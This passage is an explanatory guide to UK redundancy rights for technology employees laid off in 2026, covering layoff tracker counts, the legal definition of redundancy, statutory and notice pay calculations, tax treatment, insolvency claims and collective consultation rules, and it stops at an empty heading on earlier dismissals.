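# UK redundancy pay for tech workers laid off in 2026

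## The 2026 tech layoffs and what redundancy means in the UK

Technology companies cut 125,759 jobs between 1 January and 6 August 2026, more than the 122,606 they cut in all of 2025. The figures come from Layoffs.fyi's *Tech and Startup Layoff Tracker* and cover 264 companies in 2026 and 278 in 2025. IBTimes UK reported them on 11 August in *Laid Off in 2026* (2026). Some of the companies employ people in the UK, where the legal name for this kind of job loss is redundancy. Redundancy means that an employer dismisses someone because it is closing, is leaving a workplace, or needs fewer people to do a kind of work. Redundant employees have a right to notice and, after two years' service, to a minimum payment. Their employer also has to consult before making a final decision.

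### What the layoff counts include

The most recent Layoffs.fyi total, which the Free Press Journal reported on 2 September in *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026), is 123,305 job cuts at 289 companies. That is 2,454 fewer jobs than in August, but 25 more companies. A running total can fall only if someone corrects it, so Roger Lee, the startup founder who runs the tracker, has presumably revised some entries downwards. Totals for past years also change. Earlier in 2026 NerdWallet, in *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (2026), gave the tracker's 2025 total as 122,549 jobs at 257 companies.

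With the correction, the September figures give an average of about 427 cuts per company in 2026, at more companies than in all of 2025. This contradicts IBTimes UK's inference in the summer that fewer firms were cutting but in bigger rounds, which it based on averages of 476 cuts per company in 2026 and 441 in 2025. The same article's projection of nearly 210,000 cuts by the end of December also looks high for this tracker, since the total did not grow in the following four weeks.

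Lee counts employees laid off by tech companies and startups worldwide, and asks readers to tell him about layoffs he has missed. His count therefore leaves out cuts that nobody announces, reports or sends to him, many of them probably at small firms. It is also likely to leave out contractors who lose their work.

Other trackers use different counting rules, so their figures should not be combined into one series. *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, 2026) put the number of affected workers at 196,000 on 23 October. Adding that figure to the Layoffs.fyi series would imply almost 73,000 further cuts in seven weeks, but the broadcaster NDTV Profit put the whole of October at a little over 5,000. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gave 178,450 technology cuts up to the end of November, but these are planned cuts announced by US-based employers and counted by the American outplacement firm Challenger,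 Gray & Christmas. None of these counts gives a UK figure. A country breakdown by the UK firm Trading Platforms, reported by HR Dive (2026) in June, listed 121,072 cuts in the United States, 4,491 in Australia, 3,286 in Israel and 2,577 in India, but had no entry for Britain.

Companies attribute the cuts to cost control, pandemic over-hiring, reorganisation and AI. Lee told Crunchbase News that AI accounted for 33% of the layoff events he tracked in 2026, up from 1% in 2024 (EconoTimes, *October Tech Layoff Plans and Cuts Top 5,000, NDTV Profit Tally Says*, 2026). That share covers every event that the company or the press linked to AI. Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker* includes cuts made to pay for AI investment, so the share does not show how many jobs AI systems took over.

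### Why an announcement in California does not end a job in London

When a US tech company announces layoffs in a press release or a memo to all staff, the announcement does not itself dismiss its UK employees. Under section 136 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, the main statute on individual employment rights, an employee is dismissed only if the employer ends the contract, with or without notice, a fixed-term contract expires without being renewed, or the employee resigns because the employer's conduct entitles them to leave without notice.

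The company that holds the employment contract, often a British subsidiary of the American parent, has to be the one to end it, and must consult first. Acas (the Advisory, Conciliation and Arbitration Service), a public body that gives free advice on workplace disputes, advises in *How your employer must consult* that even an employer planning only a few redundancies should talk to each person before finalising anything. For UK employees, a global layoff announcement is therefore at most a proposal. If an employer treats the number of job cuts as settled from the start, employees can argue that its consultation was never genuine.

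### The legal definition

Section 139 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* contains the definition. A dismissal is a redundancy if it is "wholly or mainly attributable to" one of these facts:

- The employer has stopped, or intends to stop, carrying on the business for which the employee worked, or carrying it on in the place where the employee worked.
- The business's need for employees to do work of a particular kind has ceased or diminished, or is likely to. This can be the need across the whole business or only in the place where the employee worked.

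Most tech cuts come under the second point, which applies when a business needs fewer employees to do the work, even if the work itself continues. A company that hands its customer support to software meets this test because fewer employees then provide the support. The government's guidance for employers, *Making staff redundant*, gives the older example of new machinery. Moving a team's work from London to another city can also qualify, because the London office then needs fewer people to do it.

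The Act also provides that the need may cease or diminish permanently or temporarily and "for whatever reason", so an employee cannot defeat a redundancy simply by showing that the company is profitable or that their AI replacement does the job worse.

An employee dismissed for misconduct is not redundant and gets no redundancy pay. ACCA, the accountants' professional body, warned in April 2026 that employees have won unfair dismissal claims (claims that a dismissal lacked a fair reason or a fair process) where no real redundancy existed and the tribunal believed the employer had some other reason. The law firm Herrington Carmichael says one warning sign is that other people carry on doing the dismissed employee's work. This doesn't prove the redundancy was false, because a company that spreads the same work over fewer people does need fewer employees to do it. But an employer that replaces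 the employee with someone new in the same job will need to explain why it called the dismissal a redundancy.

### Who has these rights, and who enforces them

Only employees can be redundant in the legal sense. Acas lists agency workers, casual workers and people on zero-hours contracts as unlikely to be employees. The tech industry also uses many contractors, who are normally outside the rules. A developer who invoices a company for her time normally gets no redundancy pay, only what her contract provides on termination. A contractor who in practice works as an employee can ask a tribunal to decide whether she is one. People on fixed-term contracts can be employees, and the expiry of their contract without renewal counts as a dismissal.

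Employees who lose their jobs within two years of starting get no statutory redundancy pay, as IBTimes UK noted in *'I Gave It 110%'* (2026), an article about a software developer who joined the industry as a graduate in 2025. They are still entitled to notice once they have worked for a month, and they can share in a protective award, the compensation a tribunal can order when an employer fails to consult collectively.

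Employment tribunals, which are specialist courts for workplace disputes, enforce these rights when an employee or a staff representative brings a claim. An employer that skips a step may therefore face no consequence if nobody complains.

The law described here, including section 139 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, extends to England, Wales and Scotland. Northern Ireland has its own employment legislation, tribunals and limits on payments. The broad scheme is similar, but employees there need to look up the Northern Irish figures and should not assume that a change made in Great Britain in 2026 applies to them.

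### What happens to a UK employee, step by step

The employer first identifies jobs it may cut and tells the people in them that they are at risk of redundancy. Being at risk does not change their contracts, so they keep working and being paid.

The employer must then consult staff. If it proposes fewer than 20 redundancies, no statute sets how long consultation must last, but Acas expects at least one private meeting with each person. The employee can ask to bring a companion, but the employer can refuse. If it proposes 20 or more redundancies at one establishment within 90 days, the employer must also consult union or elected staff representatives collectively, starting at least 30 or 45 days before the first dismissal, depending on the number of redundancies. It must tell the representatives in writing its reasons, which jobs are at risk, how it will select people and how it will calculate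 redundancy pay. In either case, the employer must listen and try to reach agreement, but it does not have to accept employees' suggestions.

If only some people in a team will lose their jobs, the employer has to choose between them fairly. The government's *Redundancy* guide lists the usual methods: skills and qualifications, appraisal marks, disciplinary records, length of service, and asking for volunteers, who have no right to be chosen. Poor performance can therefore help decide who goes, although it cannot be the reason a job is redundant. "Last in, first out" may be age discrimination if only young people lose their jobs. Selecting someone because of pregnancy, part-time hours, union membership or whistleblowing, among other grounds, makes the dismissal unfair. An employer can skip selection if it closes a whole operation or cuts a post that only one person holds. Anyone who thinks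 the choice was unfair can appeal to the employer in writing.

The employer should also look for other work it can offer, including at associated companies. This is particularly relevant at large tech groups, which often keep hiring in one division while cutting another. Whether a job is a suitable alternative depends on its pay, status, hours and location, and on the employee's skills. An employee who turns down a suitable job without good reason can lose statutory redundancy pay. One who accepts gets a four-week trial. If they give notice during the trial because the job does not suit them, the law treats them as dismissed from their original job and they keep their redundancy pay. After four weeks, they can no longer leave and keep that pay unless both sides agreed in writing beforehand to a longer trial for retraining.

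The legal minimum notice is one week for employees with between one month and two years of service, then one week for each full year, up to 12 weeks. An employee on £90,000 a year with six full years' service must get at least six weeks' notice, worth about £10,385 before tax, and her contract may well give her more. Employees with two years' service can also take reasonable time off to look for work, but the employer only has to pay for up to two days of it in total for someone who works a five-day week.

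Employees who find a new job during their notice period may lose their redundancy payment if they resign too early. Under section 136, an employee who gives written notice to leave early still counts as dismissed only if they give it within the "obligatory period". This is broadly the last part of the employer's notice, equal in length to the minimum notice the employer had to give. Employees can avoid the problem by agreeing the earlier leaving date with the employer in writing.

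Statutory redundancy pay is due when the job ends. If it does not arrive, the employee has six months from that date to claim it.

Other claims have had a shorter limit. According to Herrington Carmichael, most, including unfair dismissal, must start within three months less one day of the end of the job, subject to early conciliation, in which Acas tries to settle the dispute before it reaches a tribunal. The Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for six months instead, and *Redundancy rights*, from Which?, gave October 2026 as the earliest date for the change. The old deadline is the safe one until Acas or a lawyer confirms that the longer limit covers a particular dismissal. ACCA notes that a poor procedure can make even a genuine redundancy unfair. Where the employer got collective consultation wrong, the maximum protective award is now 180 days' pay for each employee, up from 90 before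 6 April 2026, according to the government's *Your Redundancy Protections* page.

### What a leaving package contains

Employers often quote a package as one figure, which hides the difference between money they owe in any case and money they have chosen to add. Ben, in its guide *Redundancy rights*, mentions both statutory and enhanced pay, and tech employees commonly have shares to think about as well. The usual parts are:

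- Statutory redundancy pay: the legal minimum lump sum, which depends on age, length of service and a capped week's pay.
- Notice pay: wages for the notice period, whether the employee works it, spends it at home or takes it as a lump sum.
- Holiday pay: payment for leave that the employee has built up but not taken.
- Enhanced redundancy pay: anything the employer pays for redundancy above the statutory minimum, under a contract, a company policy or a deal.
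- Shares: stock or options, where the rules of the share plan decide what a leaver keeps.

Statutory redundancy pay below £30,000 is tax-free, while notice pay and holiday pay are taxed like wages. An employer cannot turn an ordinary leaving payment into redundancy pay for tax purposes by renaming it, because HMRC's *Employment Income Manual* instructs tax staff to apply the section 139 definition to both statutory and non-statutory redundancy payments.

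## Statutory redundancy pay and what it yields on a tech salary

Statutory redundancy pay, the legal minimum, depends on an employee's age, years with the employer and weekly pay. Since April 2026, the formula has ignored weekly pay above £751, or £39,052 a year. Many tech workers earn well above that, so their payment depends only on age and service and is usually small relative to their salary.

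### How to calculate it

The formula is in section 162 of the Employment Rights Act 1996, *Amount of a redundancy payment*. It has four steps:

1. Find the date on which the employment ends, which the Act calls the "relevant date".
2. Count backwards from that date in full years of continuous employment, stopping at 20.
3. Allow one and a half weeks' pay for each year in which the employee was 41 or older, one week's pay for each year in which she was 22 to 40, and half a week's pay for each year in which she was under 22.
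4. Multiply the total by her weekly pay, or by £751 if she earns more than that.

Years of service are counted back from the last day, so any odd months fall at the beginning of the job and don't count. Six years and eleven months count as six years. Because each year runs between anniversaries of the leaving date, a 22nd or 41st birthday usually falls partway through one. That year earns the lower rate, since only full years worked above those ages earn the higher rates, as Which? explains. Someone who leaves at 41 and a half after ten years gets ten weeks' pay, because she was still 40 when the latest of those years began.

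According to *Making staff redundant*, employers work out weekly pay by averaging the employee's earnings over the 12 weeks before the day she received notice. The average affects redundancy pay for part-time staff and others who earn less than the weekly limit, but not for a full-time developer on £60,000, whose pay is above it.

The largest possible payment is 30 weeks' pay, or £22,530. To reach it, an employee needs 20 full years of service at the top rate. Someone leaving in 2026 must therefore be at least 61 and have joined the company by 2006.

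*The Employment Rights (Increase of Limits) Order 2026*, made on 16 March, raised the limit from £719 (per a table by Employment Cases Update) to £751 on 6 April. The new figure applies where the event that creates the right to payment falls on or after 6 April, according to *Statutory redundancy pay and employment tribunal award limits increase* (2026) by the HR information service Brightmine. An employee who received notice in March and left in May should therefore have had the higher limit. The government reviews the figure every year and usually raises it in April, so people whose notice runs past early April 2027 will probably get slightly more than those who leave earlier.

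### What it comes to

A 34-year-old earning £90,000 a year with six full years' service gets one week's pay for each year, because she was between 22 and 40 throughout. Weekly pay is limited to £751, so she receives £4,506. Her actual weekly pay is about £1,731, so the payment replaces roughly 2.6 weeks of wages. Without the limit she would get about £10,385.

A 45-year-old with 12 full years' service gets one and a half weeks' pay for each of the last four years and one week's pay for each of the eight before them, which makes 14 weeks. If he earns at least £39,052 a year, he receives £10,514. A graduate who joined on her 21st birthday and leaves on her 24th gets two and a half weeks' pay, or at most £1,877.50. An employee who leaves after 23 months gets no statutory redundancy pay.

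Statutory redundancy pay does not increase with salary above £39,052. The figures below are for an employee with six full years' service, all worked between the ages of 22 and 40.

| Annual salary | Statutory redundancy pay | Weeks of real pay it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | £3,462 | 6.0 |
| £39,052 | £4,506 | 6.0 |
| £60,000 | £4,506 | 3.9 |
| £90,000 | £4,506 | 2.6 |
| £150,000 | £4,506 | 1.6 |

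Employers can pay more than the statutory amount. Which?'s *What can you expect to get as part of a redundancy package?* (2026) recommends looking for a better scheme in the contract, staff handbook, intranet and company policies, and checking whether the scheme's figure includes statutory pay.

The employer must give the employee a written statement of how it calculated their statutory redundancy pay. The statement is worth checking, particularly for someone who has recently turned 41.

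The six-month deadline for claiming unpaid redundancy pay covers only the statutory payment. For contractual redundancy pay, Acas' *Redundancy pay* gives a deadline of three months less one day from the end of the job. Government guidance is inconsistent on the statutory deadline. *Making staff redundant* gives employers a figure of three months, and adds that a tribunal can still decide to award the payment during a further six months. An employee who claims within three months less one day of the job ending meets all of these deadlines.

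### The two-year rule, before and after January 2027

Under section 155 of the Act, *Qualifying period of employment*, an employee needs two years' continuous service ending on the relevant date to qualify for a redundancy payment. When an employer gives notice, that date is the day the notice expires, as XpertHR's *Relevant date for the purposes of redundancy* sets out. The notice period therefore counts towards the two years.

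The form of notice can determine whether an employee reaches the two years' service needed to qualify. Suppose an employee aged 30 has 22 months' service and a contract that gives her three months' notice. If she works out her notice, she leaves after 25 months and qualifies for two weeks' pay, up to £1,502. If the employer instead uses a clause in her contract to pay her for the three months and end the job immediately, she leaves after 22 months and gets no redundancy payment. The Act does add the statutory minimum notice to her service if the employer gave less than that, but at this stage the minimum is only one week, which would help only someone a few days short of two years.

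The Employment Rights Act 2025 does not change this rule. On 1 January 2027, the qualifying period for claiming unfair dismissal falls from two years to six months. The government's list of changes for that date, *Unfair dismissal rights*, also covers the right to ask for written reasons for a dismissal, but not redundancy pay. Brightmine confirms that the qualifying period for statutory redundancy pay stays the same. An employee made redundant in February 2027 after 18 months will therefore be able to challenge the fairness of her dismissal but will have no statutory right to a redundancy payment, though her employer can choose to make one.

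"Laid off" also has a separate meaning in British law, which can confuse readers of American coverage. It describes an employee who keeps her job while her employer temporarily has no work for her and pays her nothing, or less than half a week's pay. According to the government's *Redundancy* guide, an eligible employee can claim statutory redundancy pay if this lasts more than four weeks in a row, or more than six weeks in any 13. She has to write to the employer within four weeks of the last non-working day in that period. The employer can resist the claim if normal work is likely to resume within four weeks and continue for at least 13 weeks.

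### Notice pay

For a well-paid employee, notice is often worth more than redundancy pay, because the £751 limit does not apply to notice pay from a solvent employer. The 34-year-old's six weeks of minimum notice are worth about £10,385, more than twice her redundancy payment.

Three months' contractual notice would be worth £22,500, which with the redundancy payment brings her legal minimum to £27,006 before tax. Her contract may instead give her less than the statutory six weeks, because statutory notice increases with years of service and the contract may still give only the one month it started with. One month is worth £7,500, but the statutory minimum overrides the contract, so she gets six weeks' notice. With the redundancy payment, her legal minimum is then about £14,891 before tax.

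Some contracts let the employer end the job immediately and pay the employee for her notice period instead, which is called payment in lieu of notice. She then gets all the basic pay she would have earned, and may get extras such as pension contributions or private health insurance if her contract includes them. Without such a clause, the employer can still offer this arrangement, and an employee who accepts should receive full pay and any contractual extras. Which? warns that an employer without the clause may also impose the arrangement without the employee's agreement.

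If an employee asks to leave before her notice ends, the employer may agree, but it does not have to pay her for the notice she chooses not to work.

### Turning down another job

An employee who unreasonably refuses a suitable job can lose her statutory redundancy pay under section 141 of the Employment Rights Act 1996. This rule does not affect her notice pay.

A refusal can have this effect only if the employer made the offer before the employment ended and the new job starts within four weeks of the old one finishing, Brightmine explains. The new job must also either have the same terms as the old one or be a suitable alternative. An invitation to browse the internal vacancies page is not an offer, so an employee who ignores it should not lose anything under section 141.

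An employee who turns down a suitable job still keeps her redundancy payment if she had a reasonable ground for refusing it. This rule decided *Commission for Healthcare Audit and Inspection v Ward*, which Personnel Today reported. The employee had become disillusioned with a restructuring. She said that nobody seemed willing to talk to her about the role on offer, and that she hadn't been told the commission was also advertising it externally. The employment tribunal thought the job suitable "on balance" but found her refusal reasonable, given how she saw matters at the time.

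The decision in Ward should not encourage people to turn down a near-identical job out of annoyance with the company. The role in that case was only just suitable, and the employer had handled the offer badly. An engineer who refuses the same work at the same pay in the same building has a much weaker case than one who would lose seniority or have to travel to an office every day after years of working from home.

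The employer makes the first decision, so the employee usually has to bring a claim. In a 2023 Employment Appeal Tribunal judgment on The National Archives website, HR staff refused posts as Senior HR Lead. Their employer dismissed them as redundant but withheld their redundancy pay, so they had to claim it at a tribunal. An employee who intends to refuse an offer should write down her reasons at the time, because a tribunal may later have to judge whether they were reasonable.

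If a suitable alternative job exists, employers must offer it to an employee who is on maternity leave or another type of parental leave, or who has recently returned from it. Their duty to other employees is weaker, but failing to offer them suitable work that was available can make the dismissal unfair.

### Tax on a leaving package

The £30,000 income tax exemption covers both statutory and enhanced redundancy pay, and employees pay no National Insurance on redundancy pay even above that figure. After her £4,506 of statutory pay, the 34-year-old would have £25,494 of the exemption left for any enhanced redundancy pay.

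The exemption covers compensation for losing a job, not money the employee earned or would have earned by doing it. Holiday pay, unpaid wages and bonuses for meeting targets are therefore taxable in full and subject to National Insurance. Pay in lieu of notice is treated the same way because it replaces wages. Before April 2018 some employers could pay it tax-free if the contract did not mention it, but the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *Redundancy* confirms that it has since been taxable whether or not the contract provides for it. Money paid for a promise not to join a competitor is also taxable in full. Employer pension contributions are normally free of tax and National Insurance, and retraining costs and help with finding a new job are usually exempt.

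Tax narrows the gap between notice pay and statutory redundancy pay, the two main parts of a basic package. If the 34-year-old receives £10,385 in lieu of notice on top of her final salary, and all of it is subject to 40% income tax and 2% National Insurance, she keeps about £6,023 of it, plus all of her £4,506 redundancy payment. Scottish taxpayers pay different rates of income tax.

The date of payment can change how much tax is due. The tax-free personal allowance of £12,570 shrinks by £1 for every £2 of income above £100,000 (Slaughter and May, *Employment rates and limits*, 2026). Suppose the 34-year-old leaves at the end of March after a full tax year on £90,000, with no other income or pension contributions, and her employer gives her three months' pay in lieu of notice before 6 April. Her taxable income for the year rises to £112,500, so she loses £6,250 of her allowance and pays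 £2,500 more tax than she would with the full allowance. If her employer paid her on or shortly after 6 April instead, the money would be taxed in the new tax year, when she might earn less.

A late payment can also be taxed heavily at first. Once an employer has issued a P45, the form recording a leaver's pay and tax, it must tax any further payment using an emergency-style code that gives no personal allowance. In an example from the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, a man leaves his job and two months later receives £55,000 of redundancy pay, of which £25,000 is taxable. His employer deducts about £10,100, as if he would receive £25,000 every month. He can reclaim any overpayment from HMRC, but may have to wait until the tax year ends.

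Each job has only one £30,000 exemption, and connected employers share it. A worker made redundant by two companies in the same tech group does not get a second exemption. If the first employer paid £25,000 and the second pays £10,000, £5,000 of the second payment is taxable. Splitting one package between two tax years does not create a second exemption either.

The Budget of 28 October 2026 made no change to these rules that matters to most redundant employees. HM Treasury rejected broad-based tax rises in *Budget 2026*. The main rates on employment income stay at 20%, 40% and 45% for 2027/28, according to the accountancy firm BDO in *How will the 2026 Budget affect your plans?* (2026). The only change BDO lists for termination payments clarifies the treatment of lump sums for serious ill health, including the medical evidence they require. BDO mentions no change to the £30,000 exemption.

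A separate Budget measure may help people who leave start-ups. Many small companies grant options under Enterprise Management Incentives, a scheme that gives employees favourable tax treatment when they buy shares. Employees who leave normally have 90 days to exercise their options and keep that treatment. The government intends to extend this to 180 days from 6 April 2027. The extension would apply only to the tax treatment, so employees would still have to check whether their company's rules let them keep the options that long.

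### When the employer cannot pay

If an employer becomes insolvent, employees can claim some of what they are owed from the government's Redundancy Payments Service, which is part of the Insolvency Service. The money comes from the National Insurance Fund. For dismissals from 6 April 2026 the maximums are:

- Redundancy pay: £22,530, calculated with the usual statutory formula.
- Unpaid wages: eight weeks, up to £6,008.
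- Holiday pay: six weeks, up to £4,506.
- Statutory notice pay: 12 weeks, up to £9,012.

The £751 weekly limit applies to each of these payments, so a well-paid employee loses much more in an insolvency than from the redundancy formula alone. The 34-year-old, for example, might work for a start-up that collapses without giving her notice, owing her eight weeks' wages and two weeks' holiday pay.

| Payment | Due from the employer | Most the state pays |
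|---|---|---|
| Redundancy pay | £4,506 | £4,506 |
| Six weeks' notice | £10,385 | £4,506 |
| Eight weeks' wages | £13,846 | £6,008 |
| Two weeks' holiday | £3,462 | £1,502 |
| Total before tax | £32,199 | £16,522 |

The state would cover about half of what the start-up owes her, before deducting tax and National Insurance from the parts that are normally taxable. The scheme would not cover longer contractual notice or enhanced redundancy pay. She can register as a creditor for the rest, but would receive money only if the insolvent company has anything left to distribute. The scheme also pays only for holiday that the employee took or built up in the 12 months before the insolvency (*Your rights if your employer is insolvent*).

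Employees must apply for redundancy pay, wages and holiday pay within six months of dismissal. They ask for notice pay in the same application but claim it later, when the Insolvency Service writes to say they can. People from abroad can apply if they have permission to work in the UK. Contractors cannot use the scheme and have to register as creditors for the full amount of their unpaid invoices.

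If a company is still trading but making statutory redundancy payments would make it insolvent, the Redundancy Payments Service may help with the payments, and the company must repay the money as soon as it can. A start-up may also stop trading without anyone starting insolvency proceedings. Its former employees should contact Acas early, because the time limits keep running while they find out what happened.

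## Collective consultation before large cuts

An employer that proposes to make 20 or more employees redundant at one establishment within 90 days must first consult their representatives under section 188 of the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992*. This duty is in addition to the payment and individual meetings due to each person. The employer may still make every cut it proposed, but consultation usually keeps employees on the payroll longer and gives their representatives information that individuals rarely see.

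### The trigger and the minimum periods

Consultation must begin "in good time". There is also a minimum gap between the start of consultation and the day the first dismissal takes effect:

- 30 days if the employer proposes 20 to 99 redundancies.
- 45 days if it proposes 100 or more.

People who volunteer for redundancy can count towards these totals.

The talks can be shorter or longer than the 30 or 45 days. If they finish early, the employer can give notice early, as long as nobody's job ends before the 30 or 45 days are up. For a complicated closure, the talks may need to start much earlier than the minimum.

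When an employer counts its proposed redundancies, it leaves out anyone whose dismissal is already under collective consultation. Suppose a company starts consulting on 60 London redundancies in September and decides in October that it needs another 50. It then has two consultations, each with a 30-day minimum, rather than one of 110 with a 45-day minimum. If it needed only 15 more, the October group would get no collective consultation. An employer that intended all 110 from the start can't use this rule to save time, because it was already proposing 110 redundancies in September.

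### Who represents the staff

If the employer recognises an independent trade union for the kind of employee at risk, it must consult that union. Many tech companies recognise none, so they can choose between existing staff representatives, such as the members of an employee forum, and new ones whom staff elect for the purpose. Existing representatives qualify only if they have the employees' authority to receive information and discuss dismissals on their behalf, so a forum elected to discuss office perks might well not qualify. If someone complains to a tribunal, the employer must prove that the representatives had this authority.

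Section 188A contains the rules for a new election. The employer decides the number of representatives, but it must be enough to represent everyone affected. Their term must be long enough to complete the consultation. Every affected employee can vote, and the employer can't unreasonably exclude any of them from standing. Voting must be secret as far as is reasonably practicable.

Affected employees include some who will keep their jobs. For example, an engineer who would take over a departing colleague's systems can vote and stand in elections for employee representatives if the redundancy plan includes that change.

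If staff fail to elect anyone within a reasonable time, the employer only has to give each of them the required information, so it helps to find candidates quickly. Representatives have a right to contact the affected employees and to use suitable facilities, such as a meeting room.

### What the employer must disclose and discuss

The employer must give the representatives the following information in writing:

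- The reasons for its proposals.
- How many employees it proposes to dismiss, what kinds of job they do, and how many people it employs in those jobs at the establishment.
- How it proposes to select people.
- How it will carry out the dismissals, and over what period.
- How it will calculate any redundancy pay above the statutory amount.
- How many agency workers it uses, where they work and what they do.

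The figures on agency workers can be useful in tech companies. If a company proposes to cut 30 testers while agency staff do similar work, the representatives can ask why it isn't ending the agency contracts first.

Consultation must cover ways of avoiding the dismissals, reducing their number and softening their effects. McDonald (2026) makes this point in *Collective redundancy consultation*, discussing Jaguar Land Rover's plan to cut around 4,000 jobs, mostly in the UK. The carmaker hopes to rely mainly on voluntary redundancies, but McDonald warns that consultation is still about more than deciding who goes.

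To avoid dismissals at a software company, representatives might propose moving staff into vacancies elsewhere in the group or delaying the closure of a product. To reduce the number of dismissals, they might suggest shorter hours or retraining. If the jobs will go anyway, they can ask for enhanced redundancy pay, later leaving dates or better treatment of unvested shares.

The employer must try to reach agreement, but it is unclear how often consultation changes the outcome. The UK government's *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation paper on reforming these rules, asks how effective the process is at preventing redundancies and increasing redundancy pay, so the government presumably lacks good figures on this.

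The employer must also notify the government of the planned redundancies on form HR1, under section 193 of the same Act (Baker McKenzie, *United Kingdom proposed changes to collective redundancy threshold*, 2026). The form is due at least 30 or 45 days before the first dismissal, depending on the number of redundancies, and before the employer gives anyone notice. This gives officials time to arrange support for the people affected. Failing to send the form is a criminal offence with an unlimited fine, whereas failing to consult leads only to tribunal claims.

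### When a plan becomes a proposal

The duty to consult applies once an employer is "proposing" dismissals, which is somewhere between a manager's first thoughts about saving money and a final decision. A target to cut costs by 10% is unlikely to be a proposal to dismiss anyone on its own, because it could lead to a hiring freeze, a smaller office or fewer software licences instead. Once managers have settled on redundancies and know roughly how many they want, the employer should start consulting. As McDonald says, consultation has to begin while there is still a chance to influence the proposals.

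Internal documents often show when an employer began proposing redundancies. The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Micro Focus Limited v James Mildenhall* (2025) concerned a large international IT company that announced a reorganisation in September 2021. That November, staff on a video call saw a spreadsheet listing each employee with a proposed outcome of continued employment, redundancy or transfer. Intense planning followed in January 2022, and a second "master spreadsheet" appeared in March. James Mildenhall, who ran a business intelligence team, used it to argue that the company was cutting at least 45 UK jobs in one business area alone.

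The employment tribunal accepted his evidence and found that a proposal to cut those jobs must have existed by early January, well before the March spreadsheet. The company had not consulted collectively, and its witnesses could not explain how many redundancies it had proposed. The appeal tribunal later found legal errors in how the employment tribunal had counted the redundancies, but the case still shows why employees should note the dates of calls, organisation charts and planning documents.

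Mildenhall also won his unfair dismissal claim, and the company failed to overturn that finding. His manager had privately chosen another team leader to run a combined team and told Mildenhall on 21 January, more than two months before the company formally put him at risk. The tribunal found a 65% chance that Mildenhall would have kept his job after a fair process. An employer that consults only after making its decisions can therefore fail at both collective and individual consultation.

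### When the decision comes from a foreign parent

British subsidiaries of American companies sometimes learn of global cuts shortly before their staff do, but they must still consult. Section 188 makes some allowance where "special circumstances" mean that full compliance is not reasonably practicable, but it expressly excludes cases where the only difficulty is that a controlling company made the decision and failed to pass on information. The EU directive behind the British rules likewise applies whether the employer or its parent takes the decision.

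Suppose a Californian company announces on 1 October that it will cut jobs worldwide by the end of the month, including 120 in London. Even if its British subsidiary started consulting that day, the first London dismissal could not lawfully take effect until 15 November. The parent must either involve the subsidiary earlier or let the London staff leave later than their American colleagues.

The subsidiary also needs enough authority to negotiate. If its managers can only repeat that headquarters has decided, representatives have a good argument that the subsidiary isn't consulting them with a view to agreement.

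A sudden financial collapse might count as special circumstances, depending on the facts. The employer must prove that these circumstances existed and that it still took all reasonably practicable steps towards consultation.

### A timeline for 120 London jobs

The company in the following example has 400 employees in one London office and no recognised union. It proposes to make 120 of them redundant, so the 45-day minimum applies.

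| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7 September 2026 | The company tells staff about its proposal and invites them to elect representatives. |
| 21 September | Staff vote in a secret ballot. |
| 23 September | The company gives the representatives the written information, sends form HR1 and begins consultation. |
| 23 September to 6 November | Representatives put forward alternatives and discuss the selection criteria. Managers also meet the people at risk individually. |
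| 7 November | This is the earliest date on which the first dismissal can take effect. |
| 9 November | The company has finished consulting and gives notice to the employees it has selected. |
| 21 December | Six weeks' notice ends. |

The 34-year-old on £90,000 would leave on 21 December with only the statutory minimum notice, or on 9 February 2027 with three months' notice. In the nine weeks between the announcement and the start of her notice, she earns about £15,600, more than three times her statutory redundancy payment. For well-paid staff, this extra time on full pay can be one of the most valuable effects of consultation.

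If the talks went well and the company finished consulting early, on 16 October, it could give her six weeks' notice that day, and her job would end on 27 November. It could not end her job on 16 October and pay her in lieu of notice, because the dismissal would then take effect before 7 November.

A proposal for 99 redundancies would bring the earliest leaving date forward to 23 October. Representatives given a figure just under 100 should ask how the company arrived at it and whether it has already budgeted for more cuts.

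### Counting by company and by establishment

Whether 120 job cuts trigger the duty to consult collectively depends on which company employs the workers and where they work. Gateley's *Redundancy series numbers at risk* advises employers to check first which legal entity employs each person, and then which establishment that person works at.

If the 120 redundancies were spread over three offices, with 85 in London, 19 in Manchester and 16 in Edinburgh, only the London staff would have a right to collective consultation. Their minimum consultation period would fall to 30 days, because London would have fewer than 100 redundancies. The 35 people in Manchester and Edinburgh would get only individual consultation, even though the directors had approved all the cuts in one meeting.

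Shop workers challenged this result after the retail chains Woolworths and Ethel Austin collapsed. Staff in stores with fewer than 20 employees could not share in the protective awards available to staff in larger stores. In 2013 the Employment Appeal Tribunal sided with the workers and deleted the words "at one establishment" from section 188. *EAT rewrites section 188 of the Trade Union Labour Relations Consolidation Act* (2013), by the law firm Jones Day, called the decision bold. For a time, employers had to add up redundancies across the whole business.

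In 2015 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that the directive allowed Britain to count redundancies at each establishment separately, and the Court of Appeal then restored the original rule. The European court held that an establishment is the unit to which workers are assigned to carry out their duties, so a single shop or a small tech office can be an establishment.

It is harder to decide which establishment remote staff belong to. An employee who works from home in Leeds probably belongs to the London office if her contract names it as her base, her manager works there and she attends it for meetings. If the company has no offices, which is a more difficult case, the better argument is that remote employees belong to the team or business unit in which they work. If each home were a separate establishment, such a company would never have to consult collectively. However,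 employers can dispute where a team or unit begins and ends.

The employment tribunal in the Micro Focus case treated the company's entire UK operation as one establishment because it had a single payroll, HR system, organisation chart and email address format. That finding is weak support for remote staff who want to rely on it, because one tribunal's findings do not bind another, and this one relied on the idea that Micro Focus Limited was in practice the employer of everyone in the UK. The appeal tribunal rejected that idea as a way of counting redundancies.

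The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that only people who have a contract of employment with a company count towards its total. This can have a large effect in tech groups that have grown by buying other firms. If three subsidiaries in the same building each propose 15 redundancies, 45 people may lose their jobs without any collective consultation. Employees can check which company is named on their contract and payslips, and ask colleagues to do the same.

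### Whether earlier dismissals count

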